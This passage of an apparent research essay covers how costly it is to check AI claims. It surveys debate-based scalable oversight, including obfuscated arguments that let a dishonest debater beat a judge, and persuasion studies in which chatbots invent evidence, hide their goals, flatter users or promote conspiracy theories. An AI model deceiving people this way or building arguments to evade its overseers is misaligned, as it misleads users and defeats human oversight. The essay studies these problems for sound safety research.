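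Even so, the pattern in the review favours the argument. Cited sources, which make an answer easier to check, tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers. Explanations alone could increase that reliance, and Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. General warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising, which fits the model. A general warning raises p a little for every claim, often too little to make any single check worthwhile, whereas a specific warning raises it a lot, but only for a few claims.

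### Whether a check prevents the harm

Some checks make people more likely to believe a falsehood. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) asked Americans to judge recent news articles and encouraged some of them to search online first. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles to provide the right answers. In the first experiment, with about 3,000 people, encouraging people to search made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative increase of 19 per cent.

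In the second experiment, people judged an article, then searched and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false or misleading, 17.6 per cent changed their answer to true. Of those who had wrongly called it true, only 5.8 per cent changed to the right answer. The effect was about as large when other people judged the same articles three to six months later, after fact-checkers had had more time to respond. It was also about as large for articles about COVID-19.

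In a fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues recorded the search results people saw. The harm was concentrated among people whose results came from low-quality sources. Unreliable outlets often copy one another's stories, and an article may use a distinctive phrase that appears on few reputable sites. Someone who searches for that phrase finds several pages that seem to confirm the story.

The simple model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that recipients who don't check will accept every claim. In the first experiment, people who weren't told to search rated only about 30 per cent of the false articles as true. First impressions protected people to some extent, and searching took time and weakened that protection. For claims like these, making it easier to search could increase the harm.

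The finding probably applies less to a falsehood that an AI system invents for one user. No network of websites repeats the invented survey figure, so a search would most likely find nothing. People may also do better when they check other kinds of material. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after searching online, and the average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9, where lower numbers mean less credible. These viewers were already doubtful before they searched, and the study had no comparison group that rated the videos twice without searching. This evidence is weaker than the five experiments with news articles, but it suggests that the effect of a search depends on the topic and on what the search engine returns.

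More people now check claims by asking a second AI system, which takes little effort. Catalini and colleagues warn that this can create false confidence, because two systems with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. Checking takes less effort and more claims appear to have passed a check, but the miss rate rises unnoticed. The results from Yazan and colleagues fit this worry. Overall, people who consulted other AI tools gave more correct answers, while visits to ordinary websites made no clear difference. But people who consulted other AI tools did clearly better only when the original chatbot had been right, and were not reliably better at finding the right answer when it had been wrong. The test was hard because the researchers had chosen questions that chatbots tend to get wrong and used the most common misleading search result as the chatbot's wrong answer.

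### Distrust as a cheap substitute for checking

Recipients could also protect themselves by distrusting claims that they can't check. In the inspection game they have good reason to, because speakers lie more often when claims are harder to check. If people discounted such claims heavily enough, a speaker would gain little by making them, and falsehoods that are hard to check might do no more harm than those that are easy to check.

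Ford, Smith and Swasy (1990), in *Consumer Skepticism of Advertising Claims*, tested whether buyers behave like this. Adult consumers were more sceptical of claims they could check only by using a product than of claims they could check before buying it, and more sceptical of subjective claims than of objective ones. But Ford and colleagues found no support for Darby and Karni's prediction that consumers would be even more sceptical of claims they might never be able to check.

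So consumers distrusted claims more when they were harder to check, but showed no detectable extra distrust of the hardest ones, where recipients most need protection. One experiment that finds no difference can't rule out a small one. The consumers also knew that they were judging advertisements, where everybody expects exaggeration. People who ask a chatbot a question may not expect it, and in the study by Yazan and colleagues, participants' trust depended mostly on their general opinion of chatbots. Distrust based on a general opinion protects people equally from claims that are easy and hard to check, and it also makes them reject true answers. In that study, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much less likely to accept its answer, even when the answer was right.

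### When other people bear the loss

So far, the model includes only the recipient's loss from a false claim. If the user puts the invented survey figure into the hospital report, the patients and the managers who plan staffing around the figure may lose more than the user does. In that case, a recipient who considers only their own loss will check too little.

Suppose that acting on a false claim costs $1,000, of which the recipient bears $200, and that 10 per cent of claims are false. The recipient will pay up to $20 for a check, although a check is worth up to $100 to everyone combined. If the check costs $19, the recipient makes it and the total loss is $19 per claim, but if it costs $21, the recipient skips it and the total loss jumps to $100. A small rise in checking cost can therefore cause a large rise in harm, which doesn't happen when the recipient bears the whole loss. Once the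 check costs more than $20, further increases in its cost don't add to the harm.

Catalini and colleagues build a theory of the economy around this problem. In their model, a company checks a piece of AI work only if checking costs less than a budget that reflects what the company itself stands to gain. It uses the rest unchecked. They define the cost of checking as an expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes for the truth to emerge, divided by the expert's experience. The full wait counts because the expert remains responsible for the result in the meantime. This makes long-term advice very expensive to check, even if it takes only an hour to read. Hiring better experts may not help, because their wages may rise faster than their speed.

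In the model, the damage to others is the amount of AI work companies use, multiplied by the share nobody has checked and by how far the systems' aims depart from what people want. A company that bears only part of this damage puts less effort into checking than would be best for society. It also has a reason to leave checking to others, because one company's checking produces tools and precedents that all companies can use. As AI work becomes cheaper, companies use more of it. Meanwhile, the supply of experienced people who can check it grows slowly or shrinks, because AI does the junior work they used to learn from.

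This theory includes no measurements, and its extreme predictions depend on assumptions about how fast each cost will change. But its central mechanism requires only that some companies don't pay for all the damage their unchecked work causes. The theory also has the same kind of cap as the simple model. Its formula treats a task that costs slightly more than the budget to check the same as one that costs a hundred times more, because both go unchecked.

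Catalini and colleagues recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance, which make companies pay for more of the damage and so give them a reason to spend more on checking. In the example with $1,000 at stake, a recipient who had to pay the whole loss would spend up to $100 on a check instead of $20. They would then make the $50 check they now skip, but not the $500 one.

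## How debate between AI systems changes the cost of checking

Another way to get more claims checked is to reduce the work each check takes. Scalable oversight researchers do this with a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. If one side makes a false argument, the other can point to the step where it goes wrong, and the judge checks that step instead of the whole argument.

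*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. In one example, a person asks where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person doesn't have to compare beaches, prices and weather, because each system raises only the point it thinks will decide the matter.

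### Following one line of argument

A counting problem from the same paper shows how much work debate can save the judge. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are really 78,498. A judge working alone would have to test the numbers one by one. In a debate, Alice must also say how many of the primes fall in each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and Bob identifies a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After 20 rounds, the judge has done about 20 additions and has only one number left to test.

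Irving and colleagues base their case on the claim that in a debate it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which is nearly the reverse of Brandolini's law. The difference comes from the rules of debate, which require Alice to answer every challenge and let Bob win by exposing one error. The maker of a popular video, by contrast, can ignore critics.

"AI Safety via Debate" describes its central claim as one that only experiments can settle, and reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debate, two players who could see the whole image took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The liar could pick whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best, but had to name it at the start. Under this rule, the honest player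 won on 88.9 per cent of the images. When the liar could change its answer during the game, the honest player won only 74.4 per cent of the time.

### Counting what the judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a judge has to read. It defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits the judge must read for the honest side to be able to win, whatever the other side does. The bits can come from the debate or from the data the question is about. The debate can be any length, since only the judge's reading counts.

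The central proof uses a method called cross-examination. Suppose a computation produces the answer in many simple steps, each combining two earlier values into a new one. Alice says the answer is no, and Bob says yes.

1. Alice writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob either accepts the computation or names a step whose result doesn't follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge reads the number of the step that Bob named, Alice's result for that step, and the two inputs.
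4. If the result doesn't follow from the inputs, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, because correct steps would have led to the correct answer. (If she instead writes correct steps that end in a yes, Bob wins by pointing to the last one.) If Alice is right and has written every step correctly, Bob has no error to name.

The step's number takes log₂(size) bits to write, where size is the number of steps. The result takes one more bit and the inputs take two, so:

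debate query complexity ≤ log₂(size) + 3

For a computation of a million steps, log₂(size) is just under 20, so the judge reads 23 bits, which is less than three letters of ordinary computer text. Each doubling of the computation adds only one bit, so a billion steps would take 33. The judge can't do much better, because if the answer depends on every bit of an input of length n, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits, which is about 20 for a million-bit input.

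Cross-examination also works on the judge's own reasoning. If the judge would have to do a long calculation, Alice can write it out instead, and Bob can point to an error in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that any question debate can decide efficiently needs only a logarithmic number of queries. These questions form the class PSPACE/poly, which is roughly the set of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, given a hint that depends only on the length of the input.

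The judge's reading is only part of the total work. Alice still has to write down a million results, and Bob has to find the wrong one. In the proof, both have unlimited computing power. Bob doesn't need it for an ordinary computation, because he can find the error by rerunning the steps. With other arguments, he may know that the conclusion is false but not know which step is wrong.

### When neither side can find the flaw

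The clearest example of a falsehood built to be hard to refute comes from Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020), which reported experiments where people acted as both debaters and judges on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, whose fatal error was very hard to find even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was wrong.

Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test proves it isn't prime, but nobody has publicly found its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime and splits the claim into two parts, that it has no factor below some number X and that it has no factor above X. At least one of these must be false. To say which, Bob would need to know roughly where a factor lies. If Bob could keep answering as Alice split the range further, Bob would eventually factor the number.

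Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that testing for primes is far easier than finding factors. They worry more about arguments that look like normal reasoning. The dishonest debater builds one by picking a relevant claim that is likely to be true if the debater's answer is right, and about 50 per cent likely if it is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and supports the answer, then defends both points in the same way.

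Splitting a false claim into smaller ones quickly makes the error hard to find. Suppose Alice is defending a false conclusion, F, and picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false. She then defends two claims, "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. Alice can split each of these again, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims, only one of them false. A judge who checked 100 at random would have less than a 10 per cent chance of finding it.

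If judges guard against obfuscated arguments by distrusting any long argument in which everything depends on every step, they will also distrust some honest ones. Barnes and Christiano show parts of two honest physics arguments, one of which had about 30 points with less than half of it written out. The dishonest side can say that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, just as the honest side says of an obfuscated argument. In either case, almost every step the judge checks turns out to be correct.

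They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only when random checking would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. The argument must therefore be either fairly short or so robust that it would take many flaws to make it fail. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

### Making fragile arguments lose

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a later protocol, which first appeared in 2025, that lets Bob win without finding the flaw. Alice, the prover, still splits a claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim where Bob's estimate seems wrong, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. A person judges the last subclaim. Alice earns more the further off Bob's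 estimates are, but only if she named the direction of the error correctly.

Suppose Alice has hidden one false subclaim among ten, and neither side knows which it is. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points, so the reward is small. If Alice hides the flaw among ten again in the next round, Bob's error shrinks to about one point, so a flaw that neither side can find gains Alice almost nothing.

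However, Bob can attack an honest argument in the same way, by casting a little doubt on every part of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a number that the protocol fixes in advance. For an argument from a two-thirds majority of studies, ρ is 4, so a 1 per cent doubt about each study adds up to at most a 4 per cent doubt about the conclusion. For an argument with 50 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 50, and the same small doubts could add up to 50 per cent. This requirement lets the protocol catch more false claims, but it also makes the protocol reject true ones when the only arguments for them are unstable.

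The method also requires a lot of computing. In the proof, Bob's work grows as 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. With ten subclaims, that factor alone is about a billion, so the method suits only arguments that split into a few parts at a time. The guarantee against dishonesty holds on average over many questions, and Bob may need a different strategy for each of Alice's. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three researchers found and fixed by changing the definition of stability.

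*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), which the same three helped to write, describes a simpler protocol. Alice again splits the claim and says which subclaims are true. Bob calculates ρ for that split, and Alice loses at once if it is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and Alice has to split and defend that one. Bob never needs to know which subclaim is false. The guarantee now holds for every question, and each side does best by being honest whatever the other does.

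Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with the claim that most published papers on a subject support some conclusion. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of them do, when fewer than half do. She must then have misdescribed at least one-sixth of all the papers, the difference between two-thirds and a half. Those papers make up at least a quarter of the ones she lists as supporting the conclusion, so a paper picked at random from her list has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing the lie. The chance that 11 such checks all miss is at most 0.75¹¹, or about 4 per cent, so checking 11 papers is enough for 95 per cent confidence, even if the subject has many hundreds.

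Now suppose Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the conclusion. A single false entry would remove the majority. With 11 checks, Bob would have only a 22 per cent chance of finding it. Bob would need 48 checks for a 95 per cent chance, and all 50 to be certain. Under the new protocol, Bob checks none of the entries and instead shows that the claim depends on every paper in the list. Alice then loses, even if all 50 entries are correct.

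Most arguments have more than one level, since a claim that a paper supports a conclusion may depend on many smaller claims. If ρ is 4 at each of three levels, one run of the protocol catches a lie with a probability of at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. The judge settles one small claim per run, so the judge needs at most 191 judgments to reach 95 per cent confidence. If every claim split into 99 parts, the full argument would have 970,299 claims at the lowest level.

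Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better. With d levels and a sensitivity of at least ρ at each, a protocol that errs with probability at most ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ judgments. In the three-level example, being right 95 per cent of the time takes at least 58 judgments. The bound holds even if the checker sees the whole argument and an honest Bob helps.

The proof makes two important assumptions. One is that each small claim at the bottom depends on a different question, because otherwise one answer could settle many of them. The other is that human judgment is a black box, so the only way to learn what a person would decide is to ask. If an opponent could already tell which paper Alice had misdescribed, they would need only one human judgment, and the lower bound wouldn't apply.

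### One claim, several checking costs

The claim about the 99 papers doesn't have a single checking cost. Suppose that only 49 of the papers really support the conclusion, so the claim of a majority is false. The number of papers the judge has to read depends on what the two sides must provide:

| Procedure | Papers the judge reads |
|---|---|
| The judge works alone and wants to be certain | At least 50 |
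| Alice lists 50 supporters, and the judge checks the list at random | 48 for 95% confidence |
| Alice lists 66 supporters, and the judge checks the list at random | 10 for 95% confidence |
| Bob knows of a false entry and names it | 1 |

The bigger lie is easier to catch, because a list of 66 must contain at least 17 false entries, while a list of 50 may contain only one. (With the list of 66, the judge needs 10 papers rather than 11 because the judge never picks the same paper twice.) A checking cost therefore depends on both the claim and the procedure used to check it. Anyone who reports such a cost needs to state the level of accuracy, whether the checker had an opponent's help, and what the speaker had to commit to.

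Debate can make the invented survey figure in the hospital report much quicker to check, but only if the judge can see the survey. Bob could ask the assistant to name the page on which the 62 per cent appears, then open that page and show that the figure isn't there. The judge could check the figure in a minute instead of an afternoon. Irving and colleagues require that the judge be able to trust the evidence that the sides reveal, and they point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever shows the coin. If the survey stays behind its paywall, the judge has only one system's word against another's.

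### Whether debate helps human judges

The theory assumes that the judge answers each small question correctly. Experiments with people are less encouraging, partly because most use short, free-form debates that never narrow down to a single step the judge can check.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one, read an exchange, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words. Among people who read the debates, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Another group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, a setup researchers call consultancy. Their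 accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

The rise of 16 points probably overstates the effect. The debate group started below 50 per cent, so guessing at random the second time would have raised its score by almost nine points. The final score, near 58 per cent, is also only modestly better than guessing. In a related test, people who read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic scored 58.4 per cent, which was not significantly above chance.

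Combining people's answers helped more. Accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when Carro and colleagues grouped judges who had read a debate and weighted their votes by confidence. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. Judgments that people made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, but only about a quarter of the judgments were that confident. AI judges gave mixed results. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

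A debater can also win votes through style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and pick the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, technical jargon, logical fallacies, or repeated appeals to information that had come up early, while the evidence in the story stayed the same. These rhetorical tricks moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. This may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges.

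In the same study, people were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this gap, because there were only four stories and each kept the same order throughout. The two stories in which the truthful side spoke second may have been harder. People who explained their choice by physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. This fits the idea that debate works best when it leads the judge to something they can check, though better reasoners may also have been more likely to mention physical evidence.

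How useful debate looks depends heavily on what it is compared with. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy, whether they started with mainstream or sceptical views. But the consultant argued for an answer chosen at random, so it was wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that this is a weak comparison. A person who simply believes a real assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time will also be right 90 per cent of the time, so debate has to beat that rate. In the two studies it reports, people who got extra help with judging did no better overall than people who just talked to the model. Its authors knew of no published test in which any oversight method had beaten free conversation between a person and a leading model.

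Earlier successes also depended on the judge knowing less than the debaters. Carro and colleagues summarise several experiments in which debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. They report that without a hidden text, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) notes a similar failure in an earlier study, though there the judge was the same model as the debaters. Debaters can settle a dispute by quoting a hidden text, but they have no such simple evidence to show if their advantage is better reasoning.

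Good judges also cost money. Researchers recruited 30 people with strong reasoning skills for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), paid them $35 an hour, and trained them for a week on 24 questions with known answers. A count of 23 bits doesn't include this expense. Because these experiments mostly fix how much people read, they also provide little evidence of how much time a debate would save someone who had to reach a given level of accuracy.

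### When the reader hears only one speaker

Debate is mainly a method of training. Irving and colleagues explain that a finished system can give its answer without a debate, and the user then has no opponent to point out flaws. If the training worked, the system will make fewer false claims, but any that remain take as much work to check as they would have without the training. Training a model to write solutions that people can follow, as Kirchner and colleagues did, affects the answer the user sees, while training by debate may not.

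A user can set up a small debate by asking a second AI system to find fault with the first one's answer. This works best when the second system can find a specific error that the user can confirm, such as an invented function in a bug report. It can fail if both systems make the same mistake, and it works badly when the evidence is unavailable. For example, a second system without a subscription to the survey could only say that it couldn't find the 62 per cent figure, whether or not the figure was real.

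## Persuasion by many claims and by misleading truths

The invented survey figure is a single false claim. Someone who spends 15 minutes discussing a policy with a chatbot may read several dozen claims, all supporting the same conclusion. Checking them takes much longer than reading them. If the claims are true but one-sided, the reader can check every one and still end up believing something false.

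### More claims, more persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Each person rated a statement about one of 707 political issues, discussed it with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Presenting facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but with so few strategies to compare, the true value could be between 0.05 and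 0.99.

Hackenburg and colleagues then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. At $7.50 per claim, the price in the Japanese fact-checking study, the checks would have cost $3.5 million. They used an AI model with web search instead, and its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate overall, but the most persuasive models and strategies tended to be less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, one version of GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. In the most persuasive conditions, models made about seven times as many inaccurate claims per conversation as the average. They made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16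 per cent.

The inaccurate claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more persuasive. If each claim adds 0.3 points, removing the inaccurate ones from the most persuasive conversations would reduce those conversations' effect from 15.9 points to about 14. An evaluation that weights false claims would therefore record the loss of accuracy but miss most of the persuasion.

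### Why listeners can't keep up

AI systems can now make claims much faster than expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters. In a separate experiment, people could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

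The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human message lengths and typing speeds, the systems made about 12 and did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Those debaters made about five, so the number of claims can't be the whole explanation.

Listeners were very poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up. A typical 14-minute conversation contained 37 claims, or one every 23 seconds, which left listeners little time to spot errors. In the CSIRO experiment, people took about 46 seconds per correct judgment with the source article open. At that speed, a listener with every source open would need 28 minutes to check the conversation, twice its length.

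Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### The price of checking a conversation

The table gives the cost of checking a whole conversation at $7.50 per claim. The last column shows how many claims a checker would have to pick at random to have at least a 95 per cent chance of finding an inaccurate one. Accuracy varied widely between models in the 2026 experiments, so the last two rows use the average error rate from 2025 and the 2025 rate in the most persuasive conditions.

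| Conversation | Claims | Inaccurate | Cost of checking all | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 2025 | 6 | 1 | $45 | 6 ($45) |
| Most persuasive conditions, 2025 | 22 | 7 | $165 | 7 ($52.50) |
| AI in 2026, average error rate | 37 | 6 | $277.50 | 14 ($105) |
| AI in 2026, error rate of the most persuasive conditions | 37 | 11 | $277.50 | 8 ($60) |

A checker who finds one inaccurate claim still doesn't know which of the others are wrong. In the third row, someone who checks 14 claims would find about two of the six inaccurate ones on average, leaving about four among the 23 unchecked claims. The recipient could ignore the whole conversation after finding one inaccurate claim, but would then lose the 31 accurate ones.

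These figures hold only if every check gives the right answer. The annotators in the Japanese study couldn't settle 29 per cent of their claims. At that rate, about 11 of the 37 would remain unsettled. An AI checker would cost far less, between 33 and 66 cents for all 37 at the prices in VEX-Bench, but it would also leave the hardest claims unsettled.

Few people would pay $105 to check a conversation about a policy. One voter's mistaken opinion does that voter very little harm, and most of any harm falls on other people. The simple model of checking therefore predicts that listeners will hardly ever check such conversations, even though the same mistake by many voters could be serious.

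### True claims for a false conclusion

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing misleading truths directly. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. An automated check rated 91 per cent of the theories as false. When GPT-4o argued for a theory and was allowed to invent evidence, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When it was told to use only accurate arguments, belief still rose by 4.6 points.

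Some of this reduction came from the roughly 15 per cent of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. In the other conversations, the effect was still 64 per cent as large as before, although clearly false claims had fallen from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent of those the model made in support of the theory. The remaining false claims may explain some of this effect, but belief in the theory rose by 5.1 points even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations.

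Falsehoods mattered more here than in the policy experiments, probably because each side of a policy dispute has plenty of true facts to use, while a false theory has fewer.

Costello and colleagues distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion. A test that scores individual claims measures only local truth. In their first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, a correction undid the chatbot's effect on belief. People learned afterwards that the chatbot had misled them, a second AI rebutted its false claims, and belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the second AI had the full transcript and the first one's instructions, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. It would also have had much less to rebut if the claims had been true.

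### Four ways to mislead with the truth

Selective evidence is the simplest case. Suppose an assistant recommends the anxiety supplement and cites four trials that found a benefit. The user can confirm in a few minutes that all four exist and found what the assistant says. But the assistant has left out eight trials that found no benefit. Each sentence scores as easy to check and passes the check, but the user still wrongly concludes that the supplement works.

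A true figure can mislead if the comparison is missing. Suppose the hospital survey does show that 62 per cent of managers plan to cut night shifts, and the assistant offers this as evidence that cuts are becoming more common, when the figure a year earlier was 75 per cent. Checking the 62 per cent still takes a subscription and an afternoon. If the survey prints the earlier figure beside it, finding the comparison takes almost no extra time, but the user has to think to look for it. People in the film-data experiment made a similar mistake with the ratings for dramas.

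Flattery may give the user nothing to look up. An assistant could truthfully call a business plan ambitious and clearly written, and leave its author to conclude that the finances are sound. The author could test the praise by presenting the plan as a competitor's and asking for its faults. This takes a minute, but an author who has just been praised has little reason to do it. Agreement also seems to make a chatbot look better informed. In the first conspiracy experiment, people rated the chatbot that argued for their theory as more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and rated its arguments as stronger. Costello and colleagues suggest that the agreeing chatbot may have seemed more collaborative because it affirmed something people already half believed.

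A speaker who hides an aim can mislead people even if no sentence is wrong. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy and had instructions to hide its goal. It moved opinion by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label saying that it was an AI made no real difference, since nearly everyone already knew. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal, the effect fell to 6.3 points, although the chatbot was the same in all three groups.

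A user might be unable to find those instructions, whereas the organisation running the chatbot could publish them with almost no effort. The experiment probably underestimates how much people can miss, because everyone in it knew that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a different result from a sales experiment in which chatbots promoted sponsored products to shoppers. About 61 per cent of people chose a sponsored product when the chatbot promoted it freely. When the researchers labelled the sponsored products and warned people about the promotion, 55.5 per cent did, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to hide its intention reduced the figure to 40.7 per cent, perhaps because subtle selling is less persuasive.

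Covert argument was weak over a longer period too. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. Covert argument may be less persuasive, or the subject may not have come up often. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, had argued a week earlier that the large effects in experiments had not appeared in the real world. An aim can therefore be almost impossible for a user to discover and still do little harm, which is another reason to measure the effort of checking separately from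 the stakes.

### The cost of finding what the speaker left out

Testers could extend the measure by scoring the recipient's conclusion as well as the speaker's sentences. The effort needed to check a conclusion would include finding whatever the speaker left out. For the supplement, the recipient would have to find at least one of the eight missing trials.

How much checking this takes depends mostly on whether a complete list exists. Checking the four trials the assistant cited won't reveal the other eight. But if a public register lists all 12, a user who picks three at random has a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one that showed no benefit. Without a register, the search has no clear end, because a user who has found nothing after an hour can't tell whether there are no unfavourable trials or the search has missed them.

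A direct question can make the omission much easier to find. If the user asks, "Did any trials find no benefit?", an honest answer would reveal the omission in seconds. If the assistant says no, it has made a false claim, which the ordinary measure can count. Similarly, if John responds to Mary's remark about Valentino's illness by asking whether she saw Valentino, she has to tell the truth, lie or visibly avoid the question. But the user has to know what to ask. A tester who already knows what is missing can measure how many people think of the right question and how long they take.

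The tester also has to decide which omissions count, since every answer leaves out almost everything. One approach is to show two groups the answer and give only one of them the missing fact. If the group without the fact is wrong more often, the omission misled people. The tester can then give a third group the original answer and measure how long they take to find the fact. This takes more work than checking sentences, and the result will vary with the recipients. For example, the answer wouldn't mislead a doctor who already knows about the eight trials.

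Even with this extension, the measure misses some kinds of influence. Many of the 707 issues in the 2025 experiments concern what the government should do. A listener who becomes more favourable to a tax hasn't necessarily acquired a false belief, so there may be no false conclusion to weight. An undisclosed aim can also matter when every conclusion is true. If a sponsored product is the best one for the buyer, the weighted score is zero, but the buyer might still want to know that somebody had paid for the recommendation. Testers would need a separate measure for undisclosed aims, such as whether the system reveals its instructions when a user asks.

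### The honest persuader

An honest persuader may make as many claims as a dishonest one, and its claims may take as long to check. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), an AI gave people facts and counterarguments about conspiracy theories they believed, without being told to persuade them. Belief fell by 11.6 points on average. When asked for the shortest replies that would still persuade, the AI made 17.7 claims per conversation, which would cost about $133 to check. Checking the same number of equally obscure claims from a dishonest chatbot would cost the same.

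An evaluation that added up the effort needed to check every claim would therefore penalise a system for being informative. Developers could improve the score by training models to make fewer specific claims, but vague answers make it harder to hold a system to account. Weighting only false claims and false conclusions avoids this, because the honest persuader scores zero however many claims it makes.

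The recipient still has to tell the two persuaders apart, and page numbers and links help with this. An honest persuader may also lose less by disclosing its aim. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosure halved the effect, but it also revealed that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal, so people may have been reacting more to the concealment than to the attempt to persuade them.

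## Ways to put checking cost into a score

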